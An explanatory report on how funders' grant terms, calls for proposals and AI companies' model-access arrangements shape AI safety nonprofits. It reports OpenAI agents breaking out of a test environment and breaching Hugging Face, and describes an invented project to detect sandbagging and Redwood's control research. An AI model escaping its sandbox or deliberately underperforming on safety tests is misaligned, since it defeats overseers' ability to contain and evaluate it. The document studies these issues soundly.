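# Grant terms and model-access agreements as pressure on AI safety nonprofits

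## Funders, AI companies and the safety nonprofits that depend on them

AI safety nonprofits study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some do technical research. Redwood Research works on AI control, or ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. METR tests how much a model can do without human help, and Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress. Others, such as the Institute for Law & AI, work on law and policy.

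Grants from a small group of funders pay for most of this work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as the channel for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's donations, and Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors.

Many of the nonprofits also need permission to use models from the frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost anyone can pay to query a released model through the company's API (its interface for other programs). Only the company has access to unreleased versions, a model's raw reasoning and its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), unless it chooses to share them.

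In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and that Redwood was relying on a $36,566,000 grant Coefficient had made in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said bluntly in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood's would not exist without philanthropy.

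Redwood needed Coefficient's money to exist and OpenAI's permission to examine OpenAI's logs. These dependencies differ because money from another funder, such as Longview, would serve the same purpose, but only OpenAI can grant access to those logs.

The funders and the AI companies also overlap. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a new funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, their founders and staff will have much more money to give away, some of it to organisations that examine those two companies.

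### How much of the money one funder supplies

The most recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, itself a small grantmaking platform, updated on 1 November 2026. The totals and shares below are calculated from its rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
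| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| All others listed | about $32M | about $138M | Various |
| Total | about $566M | about $1,850M | |
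| Coefficient's share | about 72% | about 54% | |

These numbers are rough, and Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows. The $409 million includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without it the 2025 share falls to about 67%. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its AI grants, which could make the share too low. The 2026 column is based on plans, and the OpenAI Foundation's are the least certain. In June it said it was finalising AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the OpenAI Foundation's row, Coefficient's expected share is about 62%.

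Counting by organisation also hides who the donors are. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so a nonprofit that moves from Coefficient to SFF may still be spending his money. Coefficient also handles money from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from these other donors across all its causes.

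A single organisation can depend on one funder far more than the field as a whole does. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised that sum in 2025 from a diverse group of funders, and named five. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, an unofficial compilation, reproduces Open Philanthropy's entry for a three-year grant of $28,675,000, dated September 2025. If the announcement counted that grant in full, one of the five supplied about nine-tenths of the money.

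A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens Coefficient's position in philanthropy to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but notes that AI safety has several other funders. Both points hold. A small project can replace Coefficient with other funders, but Redwood at its present scale probably can't. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its latest recommendation for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. That is about $35 million a year, roughly what SFF gave to all of its grantees in 2025.

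### Coercive isomorphism

Sociological theory about this kind of dependence is much older than AI safety funding. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that once organisations form a recognisable field, with its own suppliers, clients and regulators, managers acting rationally make their organisations more alike even as they try to change them. They called this growing similarity isomorphism. The idea came partly from their research on nonprofits, as they recall in Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*.

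DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that make organisations more alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from formal and informal pressure by organisations that others depend on, and from the expectations of wider society. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who are unsure what works copy someone who seems to know. Normative isomorphism comes from professions, whose members train in the same places and carry the same habits from job to job.

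Coercive pressure can be formal, such as a contract clause, or informal, such as a grant officer's remark that a stronger operations team would help at renewal time.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) includes two predictions that bear on safety nonprofits. The first is that the more an organisation depends on another, and the more its resources come from one place, the more it will come to resemble whoever supplies them. The second is that the more a field relies on one source of support, or on several similar sources, the more its members will resemble one another. Grantees can become more alike without becoming more like their funder, for example by all adopting the same reporting calendar because a foundation wants it.

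Funding in AI safety comes close to the conditions that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind, and model access may come closer still, since only a handful of companies have frontier models to offer. Coercive isomorphism is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but only a hypothesis. Tests of the theory in other fields found good support for imitation and mixed support for coercion. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* adds that many empirical studies reversed the causal order, treating similarity as the reason practices spread, when in the theory it is a possible result.

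The three processes are also hard to separate in this field because the funder is involved in more than one of them. BlueDot Impact trains people who want to enter AI safety. Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in general support in 2025 and transferred its own career grants programme to BlueDot in September 2026. If graduates of the same courses later run their organisations in the same way, the process is normative, but Coefficient has also helped fund it.

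### Paper compliance

A requirement can change an organisation's documents without changing anything else. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures that outsiders consider proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which protects a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

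When the rules an organisation has adopted get in the way of its work, it can refuse them and lose the support that came with them. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations more often keep both the rules and the work but loosen the connection between them. They called this decoupling, or in plainer terms, paper compliance. Organisations in one industry then tend to have similar formal structures while "diversity in actual practice" persists. For example, nonprofits with the same conflict-of-interest policy may handle conflicts in different ways.

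Meyer and Rowan argued that outsiders such as boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because inspection signals distrust and may turn up things that embarrass everyone. They did not regard this as fraud. Staff who act in good faith while keeping up appearances may be doing the best they can with rules that don't fit.

Decoupling is easiest where nobody can readily judge the output, and Meyer and Rowan named research and development units among their cases. Safety research fits well because a funder can count papers but can't easily tell whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely. Decoupling also needs some distance between the work and the party that sets the condition, and access contracts often leave less of it than grants do. A company that reads a draft report before publication sees the report itself, and an API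 key either works or doesn't.

### Telling a binding requirement from paperwork

A requirement is binding if it makes an organisation act differently from how it would otherwise have acted. Three questions bring this out.

- Would the organisation have acted otherwise? A clause that forbids something nobody planned to do changes nothing, however stern its wording. Good evidence would be a project that the organisation dropped, a policy it wrote only after the contract arrived, or its own account of what it had wanted to do.
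- Who can enforce the term, and how? A funder can hold back an instalment or decline to renew. A company can close an account or sue over a leak, and a tax authority can withdraw an exemption. Some power needs no written term at all: in October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a grant recommendation, and the money still to come, over public statements by the researcher concerned.
- What does refusal cost? The answer depends on the alternatives. The same clause weighs little when it comes with 5% of a budget and a great deal when it comes with 90%. For access there may be no alternative supplier at any price.

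It also matters whether a binding requirement affects an organisation's structure (its legal form, governance, security or staffing) or its research (its topics, methods and what it may publish). According to Manifund's summary, a call for proposals from Foresight, an institute that funds AI and science projects, includes both kinds of requirement. It caps overhead at 10% of a grant, which limits how much administration the money can support, and it requires grantees to open-source all the funded work, which limits their choices about publication.

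Few grant agreements or access contracts are public. Evidence about them comes from published texts, the parties' own accounts, or inferences from how the organisations behaved. A published text doesn't show whether anyone enforced its terms, parties have reasons to slant their accounts, and behaviour usually has more than one explanation.

A grant term is not binding just because the funder can enforce it and refusal would be costly. Suppose a funder gives a ten-person lab $400,000 in two halves and requires an annual report before paying the second. If the lab already writes such a report for its board, it can send a copy, and the requirement changes nothing, even though the funder could enforce it and refusal would cost the lab $200,000.

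Suppose the lab has never written such a report. A researcher spends two weeks on the first one, and the lab then hires a part-time administrator to write the next. The requirement mildly constrains the lab by changing its structure. If the report describes a tidy plan while the researchers keep working on whatever already interested them, their research complies only on paper.

If the only difference were that the funder wanted the report to show progress on the experiments named in the application, the lab might find in month five that those experiments lead nowhere and finish them anyway to have something to report. The requirement would then have affected the research. An outsider comparing the two agreements would see the same heading, "annual report", in both.

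### Selection or adaptation

Suppose a survey of this funder's grantees found that every one of them writes an annual report. The funder may have made them do it, or it may have picked only labs that already did, in which case its condition had no effect. The survey would look the same either way, and overlooking the second possibility is the most common mistake in reasoning about funders' influence. DiMaggio and Powell recognised this alternative. They contrasted their account with that of the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who explained similarity among organisations mainly by selection. In that account, the forms that don't suit the environment die out, and the survivors look alike although none of them changed.

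There is plenty of evidence of selection by AI safety funders. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, and Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones". Its largest donor, Good Ventures, also narrows the choice in advance. In an appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, says that a "tiny number" of advisors vet opportunities and headhunt founders, and that a new hire is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year.

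Grantees also adapt to their funders. Coefficient Giving takes pride in cases where its staff encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, and gives Redwood and Epoch AI as examples. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million renewal. This is the funder's own account, and it covers the scale of the work but not whether either organisation changed its research questions.

Some cases fit neither description. Coefficient Giving sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and it approved $160 million for one of them, Resolution, an alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving. Because Resolution is new, it cannot be compared with what it was before the grant.

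Checking whether an organisation had the feature before the funder arrived helps, but it can mislead, because organisations may adapt to what funders say they want before applying. If a lab rewrites its agenda in the spring in order to apply in the autumn, the grant date will make it look as though the funder merely selected it. The lab's earlier plans, if it kept them, would show the funder's influence, and so would a comparison with similar labs that never applied. A record of an organisation turning down a condition, and of what it lost as a result, is better evidence. Such records are rare, since an organisation that hopes to apply again has little reason to publish one.

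## What applicants must write: theories of change and calls for proposals

A funder can influence a group that has not signed an agreement or even applied. Its call for proposals usually lists the subjects it wants to support, and its application form asks applicants to describe their plans in answers that reviewers can compare. Most of these documents are public, so there is good evidence of what funders ask, but much less of what applicants would have proposed without reading the list.

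### What the forms ask

Many forms ask for a theory of change, an account of how a group expects its activities to achieve the effect it wants. The plainest request comes from outside AI, in the *Impact Fund phase2 application form* (2025) from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO). The fund helps researchers put their findings to use. Its form gives applicants 200 words to set out the steps from activities to outcomes to final impact and to state their key assumptions.

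AI safety funders ask for much the same thing in different words. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed theory of change first among its assessment criteria. Reviewers asked whether a project had a plausible strategy for making global catastrophes from transformative AI (AI with effects roughly on the scale of the industrial revolution) less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the proposed activities. Applicants first wrote a short expression of interest, and Coefficient suggested they spend no more than an hour on it. Reviewers judged it mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. Those who passed this stage then wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient expected to take two to six hours.

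The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had issued a call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) did not ask for a theory of change by name. It allowed 300 words for an expression of interest and warned that staff might ask applicants to connect their proposals to the funder's motivations. These were to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control and to find safety methods that still work on systems far more capable than people. An applicant who got that request already had the end goal of a theory of change and had to supply the steps leading to it.

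The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, asked for a "plan for impact" in one to three sentences, with a limit of 1,000 characters. A very short answer was fine if it made sense. Applicants gave more detail about money and people, including an organisation chart, a list of anonymised salaries, the names of funders who had turned them down, and an explanation of how their plans would change if they got about half of what they wanted.

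The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* has no theory-of-change field. Applicants get 500 words for a problem statement, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. However, under the criteria, a proposal should outline its "pathways for impact", including how the findings will reach the people who need them. For its smaller Challenge Fund, UK AISI asked for clear pathways to impact and for research that would not happen without the money, though every applicant has an obvious reason to claim that theirs would not.

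The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on the distant future, acknowledges a weakness in the last step of all these answers. Its description on Manifund warns donors that organisations have to rely on proxy measures, such as whether their researchers are making progress on relevant questions, and that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on those measures improves the long-term future.

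Applicants also have little room to argue for their theory of change. When Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient, announced another of its calls, a commenter asked how much of the theory had to fit into the 2,000 characters of the first form and how much could wait. That limit, about 300 words, is enough to name the steps but hardly enough to defend them.

### Building a theory of change

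A theory of change usually has five parts. Activities are what the group does with the money. Outputs are what it makes, such as a paper, a dataset or a course. Outcomes are the resulting changes in what other people do, and the final effect is the change in the world that the funder ultimately wants. Assumptions are what must be true for each step to lead to the next. A group controls its activities and most of its outputs, but outcomes depend on other people, and weak plans tend to fail at that step. One way to write a theory of change is to start with the final effect and work backwards, asking at each step who would have to do what.

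Take an invented group of four interpretability researchers, people who study what goes on inside a model instead of only what it types. They want to work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a safety test than it could. Their tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They plan to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their theory of change might read:

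- Activities: Over twelve months, four researchers train ten open-weight models to hide a skill during tests. They build probes that flag the hiding, and compare them with the strongest methods that ignore a model's internals, such as careful prompting.
- Outputs: The ten models as a public benchmark, the code for the probes, and a paper that reports where they failed.
- Outcomes: Outside testers run the probes beside their usual tests and catch models that would have passed by holding back.
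- Final effect: Companies release fewer models with dangerous abilities that nobody has measured.
- Assumptions: A model that researchers train to hide a skill resembles one that picked up the habit on its own. The probes work on much larger models. Testers can see inside the models they test. A company that learns of a dangerous ability does something about it.

That is about 140 words, so it would fit in any of the boxes above except SFF's, where the group would have to cut it to three sentences.

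It would also have fitted the 2025 technical call. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to that call's research areas, includes an area on applying white-box techniques, which use a model's internals, and suggests detecting sandbagging as one use. The area's only eligibility criterion is that projects must compare their methods with the strongest black-box ones, which use only inputs and outputs. To support this requirement, Open Philanthropy cited an experiment in which researchers steered a model through its internal features and did no better than with a well-written prompt.

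The comparison in the activities line therefore commits the group to perhaps a month of experiments. Careful researchers would have run the comparison without the criterion, but a group that mainly enjoyed mapping the insides of models might have skipped it.

### A project that does not fit

Now suppose the four researchers change their minds and decide that probes will always be fragile, because a single neuron in an ordinary model takes part in many unrelated concepts. They would rather design very small networks in which each concept has its own neuron, and they don't want to train a language model. In the 2025 call, this work falls under "more transparent architectures", an area that Open Philanthropy marked as having a high bar.

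| Line | What the group now wants to write | What Open Philanthropy asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Design networks of a few thousand parameters | An eventual language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m |
| Outputs | The designs, some proofs and a paper | Evidence that the new design is easier to interpret |
| Outcomes | Other researchers carry the design over to language models | Work on language models within the project itself |
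| Final effect | Companies build models that people can read | Much the same |
| Assumptions | What works at a few thousand parameters works at billions | A direct test in a language model |

The group could reword the application. The same call had an area called "toy models for interpretability", which carried no warning. Applicants in this area had to name an unexplained feature of large models and say why it mattered. The group would write that its small networks help to explain why large models pack several concepts into one neuron. It could rewrite the outcomes, final effect and assumptions in an afternoon. It could keep most of the experiments, although the researchers would spend more time on ordinary small networks and less on improving their own design. Contact with large models was preferred in this area but not required.

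Keeping the original aim takes more resources. Pythia-70m is a public model with about 70 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has, but matching it requires someone who has trained language models, a computing budget, and months that the group had meant to spend on mathematics. The activities and outputs lines would change because the research had changed.

The group could also return to sandbagging. All of the original document would then work again, but the group would not do the research it now believes in.

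Rewording the proposal would be close to complying only on paper. Training the language model or dropping the idea would be a binding effect on research, which the funder can enforce by rejecting the application. If the group refuses, it loses its chance at this call but can still look for money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's old application form had no list of technical areas. But the fund says a grant round takes six to eight months, and four people with rent to pay may not be able to wait that long.

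### How far the lists steer research

Open Philanthropy meant its list to steer applicants. It described 21 areas, starred eight as favourites and marked three as having a high bar. It advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid those three and ideally to choose a starred one. It also invited people who had barely thought about the subject to apply, and told them to start by reading its motivations. Newcomers have no earlier agenda to defend, so the list may well determine what they work on. The call offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

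Open Philanthropy did not claim that its list ranked what matters most for AI safety, and acknowledged that it was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for proposals on transparent architectures partly because it thought the subject had long attracted more interest than its prospects deserved. It also said that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, a limitation of the funder that still puts applicants at a disadvantage.

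*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. AISI planned to cover other areas in the same detail and welcomed projects on problems it had not listed. Applicants still had to choose a priority area on the form, which is easier for a researcher whose topic gets three pages of detailed questions than for one whose topic gets a paragraph.

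Coefficient's governance call also put pressure on the structure of organisations. It preferred researchers who worked with an established institution and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. For general support, which an organisation may spend on any of its work, it expected future plans to stay close to past successes. It recommended that organisations planning a marked change of direction apply for a project grant instead. This caution is sensible, and it also rewards organisations for continuing their existing work.

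Adapting a project to a funder's list is risky because the list can change. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. Anyone who had rebuilt a project around that call was now competing for less money. Budgets can also grow. SFF expected its 2025 round to distribute $10–20 million but distributed about $35 million, according to a copy of its site on Granted AI, a grant search service.

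The lists may have limited influence. The $40 million behind the technical call is about a tenth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and Coefficient finds most of its grants without a call. When it closed the governance call, it said that staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The largest nonprofits may never have to choose from a list, so published areas probably matter most to newcomers and small groups.

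Conversations with funders may steer applicants more than application forms do. In the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to rewrite their proposals with help from a "research sponsor" before a panel independent of the sponsors assessed them. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers, and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, among the advisers who guide the research focus. Coefficient let governance applicants "clarify and evolve" a proposal with the person investigating the grant. In 2025 it kept its technical form open for three extra months, mainly for applicants it had told to revise and resubmit. Comparing proposals from before and after these exchanges would give the best evidence of steering, and the funders have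 both versions.

SFF gives applicants far less to adapt to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) offers no feedback to applicants it does not recommend. Its evaluators change every round, and it warns that new ones may see the same plan differently. SFF therefore mostly has to select among plans rather than shape them. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, a faster award that individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve. One of those individuals usually has to support a plan before the round's evaluators see it.

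OpenGrants' *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. These figures cover only the winners, so they don't show whether applicants changed their proposals to fit the call. Applications and awards broken down by priority area would show whether reviewers favoured the areas that AISI had worked out in most detail. Even a strong tilt towards those areas, though, could come from reviewers' choices rather than from applicants adapting their proposals.

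### Whether the writing helps

The invented group could move its project to a more favourable area by rewriting three lines. This illustrates the sceptic's objection that the document describes, in a few hundred words, a route to an effect that nobody will be able to check, for readers who have told the writer what effect they want. A fluent writer can do this for almost any project. Meyer and Rowan would call the result decoupling. SFF does not generally track what grantees do after a grant, though whoever pays out the money may ask for reports.

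Still, the exercise can change a decision. The sandbagging project, for example, assumes that testers can see inside the models they test. For an unreleased commercial model, only the company can allow that, and it often won't. A group that writes this assumption down might email a few testers before spending a year on a tool they can't run. It might decide to aim the probes at open-weight models instead, or to look for signs of sandbagging in a model's answers. Coefficient suggested a similar check to governance researchers, who could ask before spending the money whether any of a project's most likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

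A group could get this benefit without applying to anyone or having a reviewer read the document. Probably few do, because people who are excited about an experiment seldom stop to list the reasons it might not matter. The argument for requiring a theory of change is that it makes them do this. That argument rests on plausibility, because no funder discussed here has published a comparison between projects whose leaders wrote one and similar projects whose leaders did not.

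A theory of change should improve most when someone challenges it. Coefficient mostly gave governance applicants no feedback at the expression-of-interest stage, so they had to find the flaws themselves. The Alignment Project gives applicants four weeks with a sponsor, which provides much more criticism but also gives the funder more influence over the research. A funder that wanted to improve applicants' reasoning without influencing their choice of topic could ask an outside critic to challenge their theories of change.

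### Applicants who disagree with the funder

The governance call covered six subjects: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Coefficient would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, but it excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. This rule would normally have excluded even a good study of bias in hiring software.

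Within those limits, Coefficient said it expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, who also disagree with one another. It added that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances. A footnote, which Granted AI's *Request for Proposals* reproduces in part, suggested readings including the *Most Important Century* series and an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra wrote these while working at Open Philanthropy.

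The two statements are compatible, since an applicant can understand a view and reject it. Sceptics could also find something to apply for, because Coefficient was willing to fund work that examined the strength of the evidence for an important claim about AI risk, or that argued a current policy proposal was unworkable or unwise. It was less open to people who think the whole subject unimportant, and they would probably have found little to apply for.

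Disagreement could also count against an applicant without anyone intending it. Reviewers scored "strategic judgment", which included being "scope sensitive", or giving due weight to the size of an effect. That standard is common among people who share Coefficient's outlook. A reviewer who thinks AI takeover is a serious possibility may see an applicant's doubts about it as poor judgement.

In its closing note, Coefficient says it is excited about the applications it has funded, but it doesn't say how many there were or what views the applicants held. A few dissenters among the grantees would be weak evidence for Coefficient's prediction, which was that there would be many. A better test would be to ask staff and applicants the same questions, such as how likely an AI takeover is and how soon transformative AI might arrive, and keep the answers from reviewers. If the funded applicants' views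 were about as far from the staff's as the rejected applicants' views were, the prediction would look sound. Coefficient could also have reviewers score pairs of invented proposals that were identical except for the applicant's stated opinion.

Neither test would detect people who read the suggested essays, decided that the call was not for them, and never applied. Both would also miss applicants who kept their doubts to themselves, which takes no more effort than rewriting three lines, as the invented group did. An anonymous survey of governance researchers, including those who didn't apply, might find some people of both kinds.

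## Grant agreements: permitted uses, milestones and reports

A successful application can become part of the contract. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute's parent department, has published the standard agreement for its own grants under the Alignment Project. The application is an annex to that agreement, and DSIT can stop a grant if it finds materially misleading information in the application. If the application conflicts with the funding letter, the terms and conditions or the other annexes, those documents prevail. DSIT reviews progress against performance measures listed in another annex, so the agreed measures matter more than the pathways for impact that the applicant hoped for.

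Few funders of AI safety publish their grant agreements. ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), a British public body that backs speculative research, publishes a template for its simplest grants, *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024). UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) publishes the standard terms of seven research councils. Survival and Flourishing .Com, a company that passes on money from Jaan Tallinn, uses a letter called *Grant Funding Award* with only five terms. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), a guide for applicants, sets out the main conditions.

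Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation do not appear to publish their grant agreements. Coefficient describes its terms in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* and *Grantmaking Process*, which refer grantees to their award documents for reporting duties.

| Funder | When it pays | Regular reports | Changing the project | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Monthly, after the recipient has spent the money | Monthly | Needs a signed variation | Unspent money, or all of it after a default |
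| ARIA | Against claims for eligible costs | Quarterly on spending | Needs prior written agreement | Unspent money, on request |
| Foresight Institute | Usually one lump sum, with tranches for large multi-year projects | Twice a year | No published rule | No published rule |
| *Grant Funding Award* | No fixed schedule | "If any" | Needs prior written consent | No clause |
| Coefficient Giving | Usually within weeks of approval | None by default | Goes to the programme officer | Unspent money from restricted grants |

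Signed versions may differ from the templates. DSIT's published copy still has a comment from a reviewer asking whether the list of defaults needs changing. Other members of the Alignment Project's coalition may use their own agreements.

### Permitted use and changes of plan

A restricted grant names a purpose, and the recipient needs permission to spend the money on anything else. Tallinn's company asks for written consent, which could be a single email. Coefficient has grantees send requests to the programme officer and sometimes amends the paperwork afterwards. ARIA requires written agreement in advance, and a recipient may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests.

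DSIT's terms are more lopsided. The recipient may not change the funded activities, while DSIT can change their scope and the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. Both sides can sign a variation, but DSIT may attach new conditions to it. If the four interpretability researchers who lost faith in their probes had been in month five of a DSIT grant at the time, they could not have just stopped, as they could with general support. They would have had to persuade the department to sign a variation, and until it did they would have owed monthly reports on their progress with probes.

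Neither DSIT's agreement nor Tallinn's letter requires consent to replace a key researcher, but a grant's stated purpose can have the same effect if it names someone. Open Philanthropy described a $636,000 grant to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, as support for AI governance work led by Jakob Mökander. If he left, the institute might no longer be able to use the grant for its stated purpose, and would probably have to ask Open Philanthropy before spending it. DSIT's agreement requires immediate notice of a merger, and DSIT can treat the merger as a default if it would fundamentally change the funded work.

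Some terms limit the money a nonprofit can take from other funders. A DSIT recipient must tell the department before accepting outside money towards the costs of the funded project, and DSIT can refuse at its sole discretion. It can also declare a default if the recipient takes money, apparently for any purpose, from a third party whose activities DSIT, "acting reasonably", considers likely to bring the department or the project into disrepute. A veto over a second donor is a serious power in a field that depends on so few, though there is no public record of DSIT using it.

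### Payment, milestones and reports

Under the Alignment Project, DSIT pays only once it is satisfied that the recipient has paid for the month's work and delivered it. The recipient submits a claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. UK AISI told applicants that it might make one payment in advance, only in exceptional circumstances. A university can easily cover its costs while it waits to be reimbursed, but a nonprofit with little in the bank may be unable to accept the grant.

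Milestones are results that a recipient agrees to reach by certain dates. DSIT's payment schedule lists deliverables beside each instalment. After each monthly review, DSIT can continue the grant as planned, cut or increase it, redefine the performance measures, or require a plan to put things right. ARIA has similar powers every quarter, and its staff may visit to assess progress. Foresight pays most grants in a single payment. All its recipients report twice a year on the milestones agreed at the start, but payment depends on reaching them only for large multi-year grants paid in tranches.

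The burden of reporting varies widely between funders. DSIT requires monthly performance reports, yearly independent assurance of spending, and records kept for seven years, though recipients can charge the auditor's fees to the grant. Coefficient requires no written reports by default, but the law sometimes does, for example when the recipient is an individual or a company. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which makes some grants on Coefficient's recommendation, collects these legally required reports. Coefficient says it typically doesn't see them and encourages grantees to spend "minimal time" on them.

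For most grants, a Coefficient investigator checks on progress by phone or by sending a form, commonly every six months. A renewal brings a new investigation that focuses on what the grantee has done. An organisation that gets most of its budget from Coefficient has a strong reason to please the investigator, though no clause requires it, so it can face pressure even without having to file reports.

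UKRI's terms put more pressure on an organisation's structure. A research organisation must have policies or procedures on matters including risk management, fraud, ethics, conflicts of interest, health and safety, equality, safeguarding, bullying and whistleblowing. UKRI can ask to see them and can suspend or reclaim a grant if they are missing. A university already has all of these, but a five-person nonprofit that qualified for a grant would have to write most of them, probably by copying someone else's, and would come to look a little more like a university. This is very close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by coercive isomorphism.

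A required policy can also change a grantee's behaviour. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which does not cover the AI programme, states that most grantees must adopt a sexual harassment policy that bans non-disclosure agreements about such claims and sends complaints against leaders to outside counsel. An organisation would have to follow those terms if someone complained about its director.

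Overhead caps limit what a group can spend on this administration. Coefficient caps overhead at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically at 15% for other organisations. At 15%, a nonprofit with $100,000 of direct costs would get at most $15,000 for rent, accounts and other costs not tied to one project.

### Intellectual property and publication

DSIT leaves intellectual property with the recipient but takes a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it in support of other projects, including by publishing and selling it. The definition of intellectual property covers all material the recipient produces during the funding period. Read literally, that would include reports from projects DSIT didn't fund. A nonprofit with several funders would want a lawyer to narrow the definition.

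DSIT has no right to approve or stop a research paper, and the costs of publishing count as eligible spending. Recipients must acknowledge the department's support and use its logo on publicity material. Coefficient allows grantees to omit its name from a paper if their field's disclosure norms permit it.

Publication requirements can also constrain grantees. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, ran a joint call with several other funders, including Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* lists Google.org's requirements. Recipients had to put code under an open licence within three months of creating it, file no patents on the funded work, and comply with Google's AI Principles, which Google can revise. The three-month deadline may fall before the paper is finished or, in safety research, before anyone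 has thought about misuse. A group that trains models to hide dangerous skills might not want to release its training code at all. The published conditions make an exception for privacy law but none for hazardous code.

Applicants who refused those conditions lost little, because they could opt out on the form and remain eligible for money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation itself. Other funders could easily copy this arrangement, and the opt-out rate would show how many applicants minded the terms.

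OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) requires grantees to send the company an interim update and a final report, but only encourages them to publish. Researchers are therefore free to decide, but an unwelcome result could reach OpenAI and nobody else. OpenAI says it will favour projects whose findings would be trustworthy whether or not they suit AI providers. Final grants may come with an agreement that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a publication clause.

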